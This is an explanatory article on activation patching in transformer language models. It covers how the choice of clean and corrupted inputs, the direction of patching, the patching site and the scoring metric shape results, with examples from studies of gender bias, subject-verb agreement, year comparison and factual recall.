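# Choosing clean and corrupted inputs for causal interventions on neural networks

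## What a patching experiment compares

Activation patching, also called interchange intervention or causal tracing, is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in some chosen respect, copies an internal state from one run into the other, lets the computation continue, and measures how much the output changes. A large change means that the copied state carried something the output depends on. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by taking its internal computation apart.

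The clean input is the one on which the network shows the behaviour under study. The corrupted input, or counterfactual input, is a version of the clean input changed to remove or alter the information the behaviour depends on. The meaning of a result depends mostly on how the two inputs differ, but also on which state the researcher copies, in which direction, and how they score the change.

### The parts of a transformer

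Most of the experiments are on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, called the token's embedding, and adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Attention heads move information between positions, and a head's output at one token depends only on the states at that token and earlier ones. The MLP works on each position separately.

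The residual stream connects all of these. It is a running vector at each token position that starts out as the embedding, and every head and every MLP takes the current vector as input and adds its own output to it. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes one layer as two additions, which come to this if one leaves out a rescaling step:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

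The final vector at each position is the embedding plus the outputs of every component in every layer. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one term without changing the others already there. Later components take the altered vector as input and may compute different outputs from it. Patching relies on this, since its purpose is to show how the change affects the rest of the model.

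### Three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the basic experiment as three runs of one model.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its internal states. The expected next word is "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output. The expected next word is "Rome".
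3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen site the researcher overwrites the state with the one from the clean run.

Suppose the site is the output of the MLP in layer 10 at the last token of the landmark's name. Up to that point, the patched run is identical to the corrupted run. At the site, the Eiffel Tower value replaces the Colosseum value, and the model computes everything downstream from the resulting mix of activations. If the model now puts "Paris" first, replacing that one output was enough to change its answer. Usually a single patch has a smaller effect, and the model's output falls between those of the two unpatched runs. The researcher then repeats the process at the next site. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters that is common in this literature, has 144 attention heads, so a sweep over its heads takes 144 patched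 runs for each pair of inputs, plus the two unpatched runs.

An informative patch lies between two extremes whose results can be predicted without running the experiment. At one extreme, the researcher copies the clean run's residual stream at every position of one layer, and the output exactly matches the clean run's because later layers depend only on that stream. At the other, the researcher patches only the opening word "The", which changes nothing. Attention heads cannot draw on later positions, so the states at that word are the same in both runs.

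### The pair sets the question

The prompt "The Colosseum is in" has several properties: it is in English, it names a particular landmark, and a location should come next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use it to show that the choice of second input determines which property the experiment traces. "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, so patching in its states locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark and recall its location. The Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the landmark but changes the language, so patching in its states locates where the model represents the prompt's language. The machinery for recalling the fact may be the same in both runs. Patching between "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the ..." keeps both landmark and language fixed, and traces which attribute of the landmark the model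 retrieves.

So the same component can show an effect under one pair and none under another without the two results contradicting each other. Heimersheim and Nanda's other example pairs "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that treat the two politicians differently. It cannot find the components that make the model answer with a country, even though the answer may depend on them, because they do the same thing in both runs and replacing a state with an identical one changes nothing. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

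Ablation, the older practice of removing a component's contribution, gives the researcher less control over what the experiment tests. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, which makes it a form of patching. Zeros and averages remove everything the component contributed, whether that concerned the language, the landmark or the type of sentence, so the researcher cannot tell which loss caused a drop in performance. The component may also never output anything like zeros on ordinary text, in which case zero ablation gives the rest of the model an off-distribution state, meaning one unlike those that ordinary inputs produce. A value from a second real input is one the component does produce, although the mixture of the two runs may still be unusual.

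### What a usable pair needs

The two inputs should differ in the information under study and in as little else as possible. Suppose a researcher replaced "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "My brother plays the". A patch that restored "Paris" might have supplied the landmark, the fact that a place name comes next, or both, and the researcher could not tell which. Swapping one landmark for another avoids this problem. Researchers usually do this by token replacement, which exchanges the key words for comparable words of the same token length.

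The length matters because patching copies a state from a position in one run to the same position in the other. If one input has an extra token, every position after it is shifted, and the state that belongs to "is" may land on "in". *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from damaged inputs, limits its patching to corruptions that replace or misspell words, and discards every pair whose token counts differ. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are a usable pair only if the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits both names into the same number of tokens. The Italian prompt works better as an illustration than as an experiment because its tokens may not line up with the English ones.

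The model should also give the correct answer on both inputs. If it fails on the clean input, there is no behaviour to trace. If it fails on the corrupted one, the comparison is no longer between two workings of the same mechanism, and a patch may be repairing a broken computation as well as supplying a different landmark. Mueller and colleagues ask for good performance on originals and counterfactuals alike, and their own table of scores shows why one has to check: GPT-2 small gets 0.92 on a task of completing a sentence with the right name and 0.06 on simple four-way multiple-choice questions. A patching study of this model on the second task would have next to nothing to explain. (Noise corruption, which adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, gives up this requirement, because a prompt with noise in it has no correct answer of its own.)

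Zhang and Nanda built a set of 145 factual pairs of this kind, with equal token lengths and different answers within each pair. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, gave the correct token an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts, but it may not have been right on every one. Both prompts in a pair are ordinary sentences, so each could be the clean input in one experiment and the corrupted input in another.

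### Scoring the patched run

The most common score is the logit difference, the model's logit for the correct answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong answer. For the running example, the correct answer is the one that belongs to the clean input and the wrong one belongs to the corrupted input:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$$

LD is computed from the same two tokens in all three runs, so it is positive in the clean run and, if the model places the Colosseum correctly, negative in the corrupted run. A component that raises the logits of all cities by the same amount does not change LD, which is usually desirable when the experiment is about which city the model chooses.

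Raw logit differences vary a lot between prompts and models. To make patches comparable, Zhang and Nanda divide the change that a patch causes by the whole distance between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch left the output unchanged from the corrupted run, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean output. For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. The patch moved the logit difference three quarters of the way from its corrupted value, which favors Rome, to its clean value, which favors Paris.

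Effects at different sites need not add up to 1, so 0.75 is not the share of the behaviour that resides at this site. Two sites can each have an effect of 0.75, and a patch can have an effect below 0 or above 1. Effects near the middle of the scale can also mislead. With the same invented numbers, a patch that only removed the model's preference between the two cities would bring the logit difference to 0 and produce an effect of 0.5, without supplying any information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's score as well, although they trust the logit difference most.

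The result for the same patch also depends on the score used. If Paris and Rome are the only possible answers in the invented example, logit differences of 4, 2 and −4 correspond to probabilities for Paris of about 98%, 88% and 2%. Applying the normalised formula to these probabilities gives 0.90 instead of 0.75. A weaker patch that moved the logit difference from −4 to −2 would score 0.25 on logits but only about 0.10 on probability. The same change in logit difference changes the probability less near 0 or 1 than near the middle of the range, so a site with a modest contribution can look negligible or decisive depending on the output before the patch.

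The patching effect is divided by the difference between the clean and corrupted scores, so when that difference is small, a trivial change in the patched run looks like a large effect. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, deals with this by keeping only pairs whose clean score is above zero and exceeds the corrupted score by more than 0.5.

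The term "faithfulness" has different meanings in different papers. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the same ratio to the logit of the correct answer alone and calls the result faithfulness. More often, the word describes a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains after researchers ablate everything outside it.

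### Denoising and noising

The experiment so far used denoising, which copies a clean state into the corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted state into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. Neither term implies random noise. Many papers call the run that receives the copied state the base and the run that supplies it the source, so the base is the corrupted run in denoising and the clean run in noising. For noising, the natural measure of effect is the fraction of the clean-to-corrupted gap that the patch removes, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted).

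Denoising and noising the same site often give effects of different sizes. In the invented example, denoising a site raised the logit difference from −4 to 2, an effect of 0.75. Noising the same site might lower it only from 4 to 3, an effect of 0.125, and both measurements would be correct.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the gap with circuits of three parts, A, B and C, in which A and B feed into C and only C feeds into the output. Each part has the value 1 in its clean state and 0 in its corrupted state. In an AND circuit, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1, while in an OR circuit, C is 1 if at least one of them is. The researcher patches one part at a time, undoing each patch before making the next.

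| Circuit | Part patched | Denoising (A and B start at 0) | Noising (A and B start at 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A alone, or B alone | C stays 0, nothing returns | C falls to 0, behaviour breaks |
| AND | C | behaviour returns | behaviour breaks |
| OR | A alone, or B alone | C rises to 1, behaviour returns | C stays 1, nothing breaks |
| OR | C | behaviour returns | behaviour breaks |

In the AND circuit, noising exposes all three parts, but denoising exposes only C, because restoring A has no effect while B is still corrupted. In the OR circuit, denoising exposes all three and noising exposes only C, because B keeps C active after the researcher corrupts A. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. The table shows that a state can pass either test and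 fail the other.

Their toy example, a transformer that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", contains an AND circuit. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". With two random words as the corrupted input, noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the behaviour, but only denoising the neuron restores it. The neuron's clean value already includes the effect of everything upstream, so restoring the neuron is enough even if the head stays corrupted. It would be a mistake to conclude that the head plays no part.

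The choice of input pair can change this result. If the corrupted input replaces only "Nobel" and keeps "Peace", the embedding of "Peace" is the same in both runs. Denoising the head alone is then enough to restore "Prize", and noising no longer identifies the embedding of "Peace" as relevant. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend narrow changes for exploration. In their experience, denoising tends to miss parts and noising tends to flag too many, and a small difference between the inputs reduces both tendencies.

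*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves the AND and OR results for circuits whose final part feeds the output directly. It adds a third case, the ADDER, in which the contributions of A and B sum, and noising and denoising each expose every part. The paper also considers searches that do not reset the network after each trial. When such a search uses noising on an OR circuit and starts with A, corrupting A changes nothing, so A stays corrupted. Corrupting B then breaks the behaviour, so the search keeps B and discards A. If the search starts with B, it keeps A instead.

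Chen and colleagues then sorted the connections in GPT-2 small by which direction of patching had found them, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. Almost all the connections that only denoising had found, the supposed OR gates, came from components with the same function, and removing one of them had little effect on the output. This fits the idea that they are interchangeable backups. The sorting assumes that the two searches are comparable when they return equal numbers of connections. If they aren't, ADDER connections end up in the wrong class. Real backups also compensate only partly, unlike a logical OR. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, who take the figure from earlier work, a backup component makes up for about 70% of what the model loses, so a noising experiment would usually still show the remaining 30%.

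Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn the gap between the directions into a number, the interaction effect. It is the part of a patching effect that depends on whether the rest of the model is in its clean or its corrupted state. With Y for the score of a run, before any normalising, they show that it equals the noising effect minus the denoising effect:

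$$\text{INT} = (Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}}) - (Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}})$$

For part A of the AND circuit, this is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. For part A of the OR circuit, it is (1 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −1, and for an ADDER it is 0. Real components can fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that noising is the current default for measuring a component's importance, and if so, standard practice understates the importance of redundant parts.

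Running both directions on a trained model is practical. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports results for both, using R², which measures how well predictions fit the data. Denoising the network's first block restored 99.99% of the gap between the corrupted and clean values, and noising it removed 98.7%, so the evidence for that block does not depend on the direction. The two directions gave different results for the later blocks. Noising any one of these blocks removed at most 3.6% of the gap, which on its own would have suggested that they hardly matter.

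### Where to patch

A site can be as large as the whole state at one position or as small as a single direction within it. From coarse to fine, the usual choices are:

- the residual stream at one layer and one token position, which holds everything that earlier components have added there
- the output of one layer's attention block or MLP
- the output of a single attention head, at one position or at all of them
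- one connection between two components, so that only the receiving component gets the altered value (path patching)
- a single neuron, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-describes a state as a combination of a few active features out of many
- a direction or subspace of a state, which a researcher can choose by hand or train with distributed alignment search (DAS)

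Patches at opposite ends of this list test different things. A patch to the residual stream can show that the landmark's identity is present at a given layer and position, but not which component put it there. A patch to one head's output changes only what that head adds. The division into components is also partly a matter of convenience. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that patching a neuron means patching a subspace that lies along that neuron's axis, and a model need not store a piece of information along such an axis.

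Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream, moving to finer sites once the region is known, and leaving connections for last. There are more of these finer sites, so patching all of them in a large model takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching is a common shortcut that estimates the effects of all the patches from gradients instead of running each one. The direction of patching still matters with this method. According to Chen and colleagues' analysis, the noising version misses every connection into an OR gate, while a step-by-step search would keep one.

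## Pronouns, verbs and years: how far apart the two inputs should be

Patching in language models draws heavily on causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through some intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which affects the disease too. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. The treatment was a one-word change to the prompt, and the intermediate variable was a neuron or an attention head.

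### Gender bias

Vig and colleagues use "The nurse said that" as their worked example. The model gives "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. They measure the bias by the ratio of "he" to "she", which here is 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect of the change is the proportional increase, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. They built 2,873 prompts of this kind from 17 sentence templates and 169 occupations, changing stereotypically female occupations to "man" and stereotypically male ones to "woman".

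To measure a neuron's indirect effect, Vig and colleagues kept the prompt "The nurse said that" and set the neuron, at the word "nurse", to its value in the "man" run. To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" in the prompt and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. If the nurse sentence counts as the clean input, because it shows the bias, the indirect effect comes from noising. The direct effect combines a corrupted prompt with a clean neuron value, as denoising does, but they compared the result with the clean run instead of the corrupted one.

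The attention-head experiments used longer prompts from existing datasets, mainly Winobias. An example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which continues with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse and "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. The other input changes only "she" to "he". The experiments copy the head's attention weights, which set how much the head draws on each earlier word.

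The two edits pointed to different parts of GPT-2 small. With the pronoun edit, patching ten heads matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six that the search picked were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the network. With the occupation edit, patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them, and more than half of these were in the embedding or the first layer. The early location is not very surprising, since the patching was done at the word the edit replaces, where the embeddings differ before any layer has run. When only the pronoun changes, the model still has to use attention to connect it to the nurse or the farmer.

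Both edits change a single word, but in GPT-2 small the average total effect was 112 for the occupation prompts and 0.25 for the pronoun prompts. The 0.25 is an average over only 87 of the 160 pronoun prompts. Vig and colleagues dropped the prompts on which the edit moved the output in the wrong direction, then the quarter of the rest with the weakest effects. Without this filter the average was 0.115.

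"Nurse" and "man" also differ in more than gender. Only "nurse" names an occupation, and it suggests a gender where "man" states one. A neuron with a large effect could carry the stereotype, the literal gender, or both. *GKnow* (2026), which tests for gender bias and factual gender separately, gives some reason to think the two are hard to separate. On a pronoun task, its circuit for stereotype prompts preserved more of the model's behaviour than the circuit the same search had found for that task.

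### Subject and verb

Agreement between subject and verb allows a narrower edit. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) used Vig and colleagues' method but changed only the number of the subject noun, from "author" to "authors" or the reverse. In a prompt such as "The mother behind the cars", they changed "mother" and left "cars" alone. Any effect of a patch must then come from the subject's number, because the noun nearest the verb is the same in both runs. They sampled 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures.

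When the verb directly followed the subject, the effects of GPT-2's most influential neurons rose toward the last layers. When anything came between the two, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at the embedding and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues think the two patterns may come from different mechanisms. The edit was the same in both cases, so the results of patching also depend on the words that stay fixed.

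Attention heads gave no consistent result with this edit, which is odd because only attention can move the subject's number to a later position. If the experiment again copied attention weights, the reason may be that the swap changes the information a head moves but not the positions it attends to. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) patches sparse-autoencoder features instead, and does describe a route through attention. Features at the subject detect its number, attention carries this to the last position, and features there favour the matching verb form. The circuits for agreement across a prepositional phrase and across a relative clause share more than 85% of their features, which fits Finlayson and colleagues' finding that separated subjects and verbs form one group.

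Later studies have kept this design. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reduces the pair to "The author" and "The authors", scored by the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses templates such as "The guard near the doctors" and adds 80 sentences from WikiText with hand-written opposite-number versions, in which every subject and verb is a single token. The sign of the score matters when comparing such papers. *RelP* (2025) scores "The secretaries near the cars" by the probability of "has" minus that of "have", so a component that helps the model choose the correct verb lowers the score.

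### Years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit ending above 32 is a sensible continuation, so they added up the probabilities of all endings above the start year and subtracted the probabilities of all the others. The model averaged 81.7% on this score, which runs from −100% to 100%.

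The tokenizer restricted which years Hanna and colleagues could use. GPT-2's tokenizer represents 1700 as one token, for example, so the token "17" followed by "00" would never occur in ordinary text. They kept only years from the twelfth to eighteenth centuries that split into two tokens, with start years ending in 02 to 98.

The corrupted input replaces the last two digits of the start year with 01, so 1732 becomes 1701. The noun, the century and the rest of the sentence stay the same. Using 01 makes errors easy to see because nearly every two-digit ending is above it. If a component that normally favours endings above 32 receives its input from the 1701 prompt, it will also favour 02 to 32, which count as wrong for 1732.

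Hanna and colleagues patched individual paths through the model in the noising direction. They found that attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 make later years more likely. When only the paths in this circuit received the ordinary prompt and everything else received the 01 version, the score was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original.

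These pairs all differ in one token, but some are much closer than others. Changing 1702 to 1701 makes one more ending valid, while changing 1798 to 1701 makes 97 more valid. An average over the dataset therefore mixes pairs whose correct answers are nearly the same with pairs whose correct answers are almost opposite.

### What noising measures besides the component

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the interaction effect, the gap between noising and denoising, to the transformer's architecture. Every component has a bypass, made up of the residual stream, which carries earlier information past it, and the other heads in its layer, which add their own outputs. A patch changes the component but leaves the bypass with its values from the original input. Later layers then combine the two, and the result need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

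In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' account, denoising measures the component's pure effect, because the bypass stays corrupted and only the component brings in anything from the clean input. Noising measures the pure effect plus the interaction. Separating the two requires four runs, as with this invented component:

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Clean input, nothing patched | 4 |
| Corrupted input, nothing patched | 0 |
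| Corrupted input, clean component (denoising) | 1 |
| Clean input, corrupted component (noising) | 3.5 |

The pure effect is 1 − 0 = 1. The noising effect is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so the interaction is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A study that used only noising would report half the effect that a denoising study reports, and could not distinguish this component from one with a pure effect of 0.5. The negative sign means that the component adds less when the rest of the model is already in its clean state, as happens with backup heads. Measuring the interaction for every head takes one extra run per head, since all heads share the two unpatched runs. For GPT-2 small, this raises the total from 146 runs per pair of inputs to 290.

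Which effect counts as "pure" depends on which input is called clean, and this matters for a pair like "nurse" and "man". Swapping the labels turns the denoising effect into a noising effect of the opposite sign, and vice versa. The interaction stays the same, since it equals the sum of the two unpatched scores minus the sum of the two patched ones. Vig and colleagues count the edit as the treatment and call the effect of patching into the unedited run the natural indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call that quantity the pure indirect effect and use "natural indirect effect" for noising. Two papers that report a natural indirect effect may therefore have patched in opposite directions.

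### Why closer inputs give a smaller interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of the interaction:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \times \lVert \delta_B \rVert \times \text{maximum curvature}$$

Here the first factor is how much the component's output changes between the clean and corrupted inputs, and the second is how much everything that bypasses the component changes. The curvature describes the whole computation from that point to the final score. If the score changes linearly with the residual stream, the curvature is zero and there is no interaction, however different the inputs are. If the relationship is nonlinear, so that the effect of one change depends on another, an interaction is possible.

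A small formula reproduces the invented example. Let m be the state of the component and b the state of the bypass, each 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run:

$$Y = m + 3.5\,b - 0.5\,mb$$

The last term is the interaction. Suppose a closer pair of inputs moves m and b only half as far, from 0 to 0.5. The pure effect halves to 0.5, but the interaction shrinks to a quarter, −0.125, because it depends on the product of the two movements. Noising now gives 0.375, which is three quarters of the pure effect, up from half. As the inputs get closer, the two directions give more similar results for every component and are more likely to rank the components in the same order.

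Vig and colleagues had already found something similar in 2020, when they compared each head's effect in the edited pronoun sentences with its effect in the originals. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04, where 1 would mean that the two effects match on average, but it left about a fifth of the variation unexplained (R² of 0.78). Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the near match to the closeness of "she" and "he".

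The occupation prompts gave a very different result for neurons. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of all neurons added up to 4.0, but patching all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another. Some of the gap may come from the score, though, which is a ratio of probabilities. Changes that add in the logits multiply in this ratio. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it and have an effect of 3, even if neither neuron influences the other.

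### Do the two directions rank heads in the same order?

To see how much the interaction matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by their noising effects and again by their denoising effects. They computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small it was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, 0.603 for gender bias and 0.513 for greater-than. Either direction therefore gives nearly the same list of heads for agreement, but the choice of direction changes the list a good deal for greater-than.

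Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the differences by how similar the two prompts are in meaning. This is plausible and agrees with their bound, but the comparison across tasks is weak evidence for it. The agreement and greater-than pairs each change only one word or number, so the amount of changed text cannot explain a drop from 0.996 to 0.513. The tasks also differ in how later layers use the information and in how the experimenters score the output. Comparisons within a single task are better evidence. On a name-completion task, the correlation is high or low depending on which names the researcher changes. In a separate check on that task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched state of six heads from its clean to its corrupted value, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

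Rank correlations count every head equally, including the many whose effects are close to zero and whose order is partly accidental. In the greater-than task, they also leave out the MLPs, which do most of the final computation. A value of 0.513 therefore does not necessarily mean that the directions disagree about the few heads that matter most. Weighting heads equally also helps explain why gender bias has a correlation of only 0.603 even though Vig and colleagues found nearly equal effects on their pronoun prompts, since heads with large effects dominate a fitted line.

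The correlation depends on the model as well as the pair. For greater-than, it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, so a head's rank in one direction barely predicts its rank in the other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could not run this task on their Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, which do not produce the two-digit ending as a single token, so the result may not hold for more recent architectures. Still, a researcher who found good agreement between the directions in a small model would have to check again in a larger one.

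The MLPs in the greater-than circuit also interact. Replacing the output of MLP 1 with its average over the 01 prompts lowered the score, here a difference between average logits, by 0.374. Doing the same to MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops. Each MLP partly compensates when the other is replaced, so patching them one at a time understates their combined effect.

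### Benchmarks built from compiled programs

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers whose correct circuit they know in advance. The Tracr compiler produces such models by turning short human-written programs into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of cases where a patch changed the output.

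This is because Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and each operation uses only the variables it needs. Patching one component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of these operations also uses another variable that differs between the two inputs, such as when it compares two counts.

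This makes the programs a poor test of the choice between noising and denoising. On 99 of the 129, both directions give the same effect for every component, so a method that uses only one of them does just as well. A method could score perfectly on those 99 and still miss redundant components in GPT-2, where interactions are common. Compiled programs remain useful for checking that a method finds simple circuits at all. For comparing noising with denoising, results on the 30 programs with some interaction would be more informative than an average over the full set.

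### What close inputs leave out

A small interaction can also mean that a pair of inputs leaves out most of the mechanism, so making the two inputs as similar as possible is not always best. A component with the same state on both inputs shows no effect in either direction, so the two directions give identical results for it even if the task depends on it.

The greater-than task has a clear example of such a gap. Hanna and colleagues' two prompts both have the form "lasted from the year ... to the year" and differ only in their digits. Patching between them can find components that depend on the start year, but not whatever makes the model favour later years over earlier ones. Hanna and colleagues learned something about that only by trying other sentences. Given a prompt of the form "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still favours endings above 32 and uses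 the same circuit. Whatever activates the circuit apparently does not depend on whether the prompt says "started" or "ended".

The name-completion task shows the same drawback. When the corrupted prompt only exchanges the two names, noising and denoising give nearly the same results, but four heads that help detect a repeated name all drop out of the top 26. One of them ranks second when the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore treat the interaction as information about the circuit and do not recommend choosing inputs to remove it. A close pair is better for finding which components carry one particular fact, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. To find the components that recognise the task, a researcher needs a second pair in which the task itself changes, and should expect the results of noising and denoising to differ more.

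## Factual recall: adding noise or replacing the subject

Writing a matched second prompt takes work, and some prompts have no obvious counterpart. Researchers can instead corrupt the original prompt with random noise. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising.

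### Causal tracing step by step

Meng and colleagues sampled 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the expected next word is "Seattle". They used the usual three runs, but in the corrupted run they kept the same prompt and added Gaussian noise only to the embeddings of the subject, here the Space Needle. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. In the patched run, they kept the noise but restored the state at one token and one layer to its clean value.

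The effect of restoring a state is the increase in the correct answer's probability from the corrupted run to the patched run. The experiment used ten noise samples for each prompt and repeated the restoration at each token and layer.

The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. This strong effect so early in the sentence was the new finding. States in the final layers at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, as expected.

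Meng and colleagues then patched the outputs of MLPs and attention blocks separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

Meng and colleagues also checked whether the restored states act through the MLPs. They inserted a clean state at the last subject token as before, but froze the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention blocks did not produce this pattern. They concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of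 the prompt.

Some prompts differ from the average pattern. For a prompt about Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and for one about Madame de Montesson's place of death, it was "Madame". The average traces for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) were similar to those for GPT-2 XL, although the effects peaked in different layers.

### How much noise to add

Meng and colleagues tried several other kinds of noise. Uniform noise within three standard deviations and Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings both gave smaller effects that were still large enough to trace. Also adding noise to the token after the subject changed little. But when they cut the noise to one standard deviation, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs became so small that they could hardly detect the effects of individual states.

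The amount of noise therefore matters more than its exact shape. If the model can still recover the correct answer from the noised input, a patch has nothing to restore. Heimersheim and Nanda credit Zhang and Nanda with finding that this can happen at a noise level just slightly below the original one.

Papers that follow the same procedure don't always use the same noise level. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues give a noise value of 0.025. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) cites them for a standard deviation of 0.094 in the same model. The two don't match even if 0.025 is a variance, which would make the standard deviation about 0.158. Because the method is sensitive to the noise level, traced peaks are hard to compare across papers unless each paper reports how far the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer.

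### Replacing the subject

Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment in GPT-2 XL on their 145 pairs of factual prompts. One pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", with the answers Paris and Kyoto. They corrupted each prompt once with noise and once by replacing tokens, then restored the MLP layers at the last subject token, five neighbouring layers at a time.

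With noise, the effects had a clear peak around layer 16, as in the original study. With token replacement, the peak nearly disappeared, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Effects were also more concentrated with noise in GPT-2 large.

One possible reason is that the Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji are both famous landmarks, so replacing one with the other keeps that information, whereas noise removes everything about the subject. Restoring a state after adding noise may therefore help partly by supplying the information that the subject is a landmark. Another possible reason is that a replaced subject introduces a competing answer. The patched state has to outweigh whatever the rest of the model has already computed about Kyoto, while a noisy prompt may not favour any particular city.

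Zhang and Nanda suspect another cause: noisy embeddings put the model off-distribution and disrupt the computation they are meant to reveal. Their evidence comes from attention heads on a name-completion task, so it only indirectly supports this explanation in the case of factual recall. The peak heights alone are not enough to distinguish between these causes. The retest weakens the evidence that recall is concentrated in a few middle layers, but it does not rule out that MLPs recall facts.

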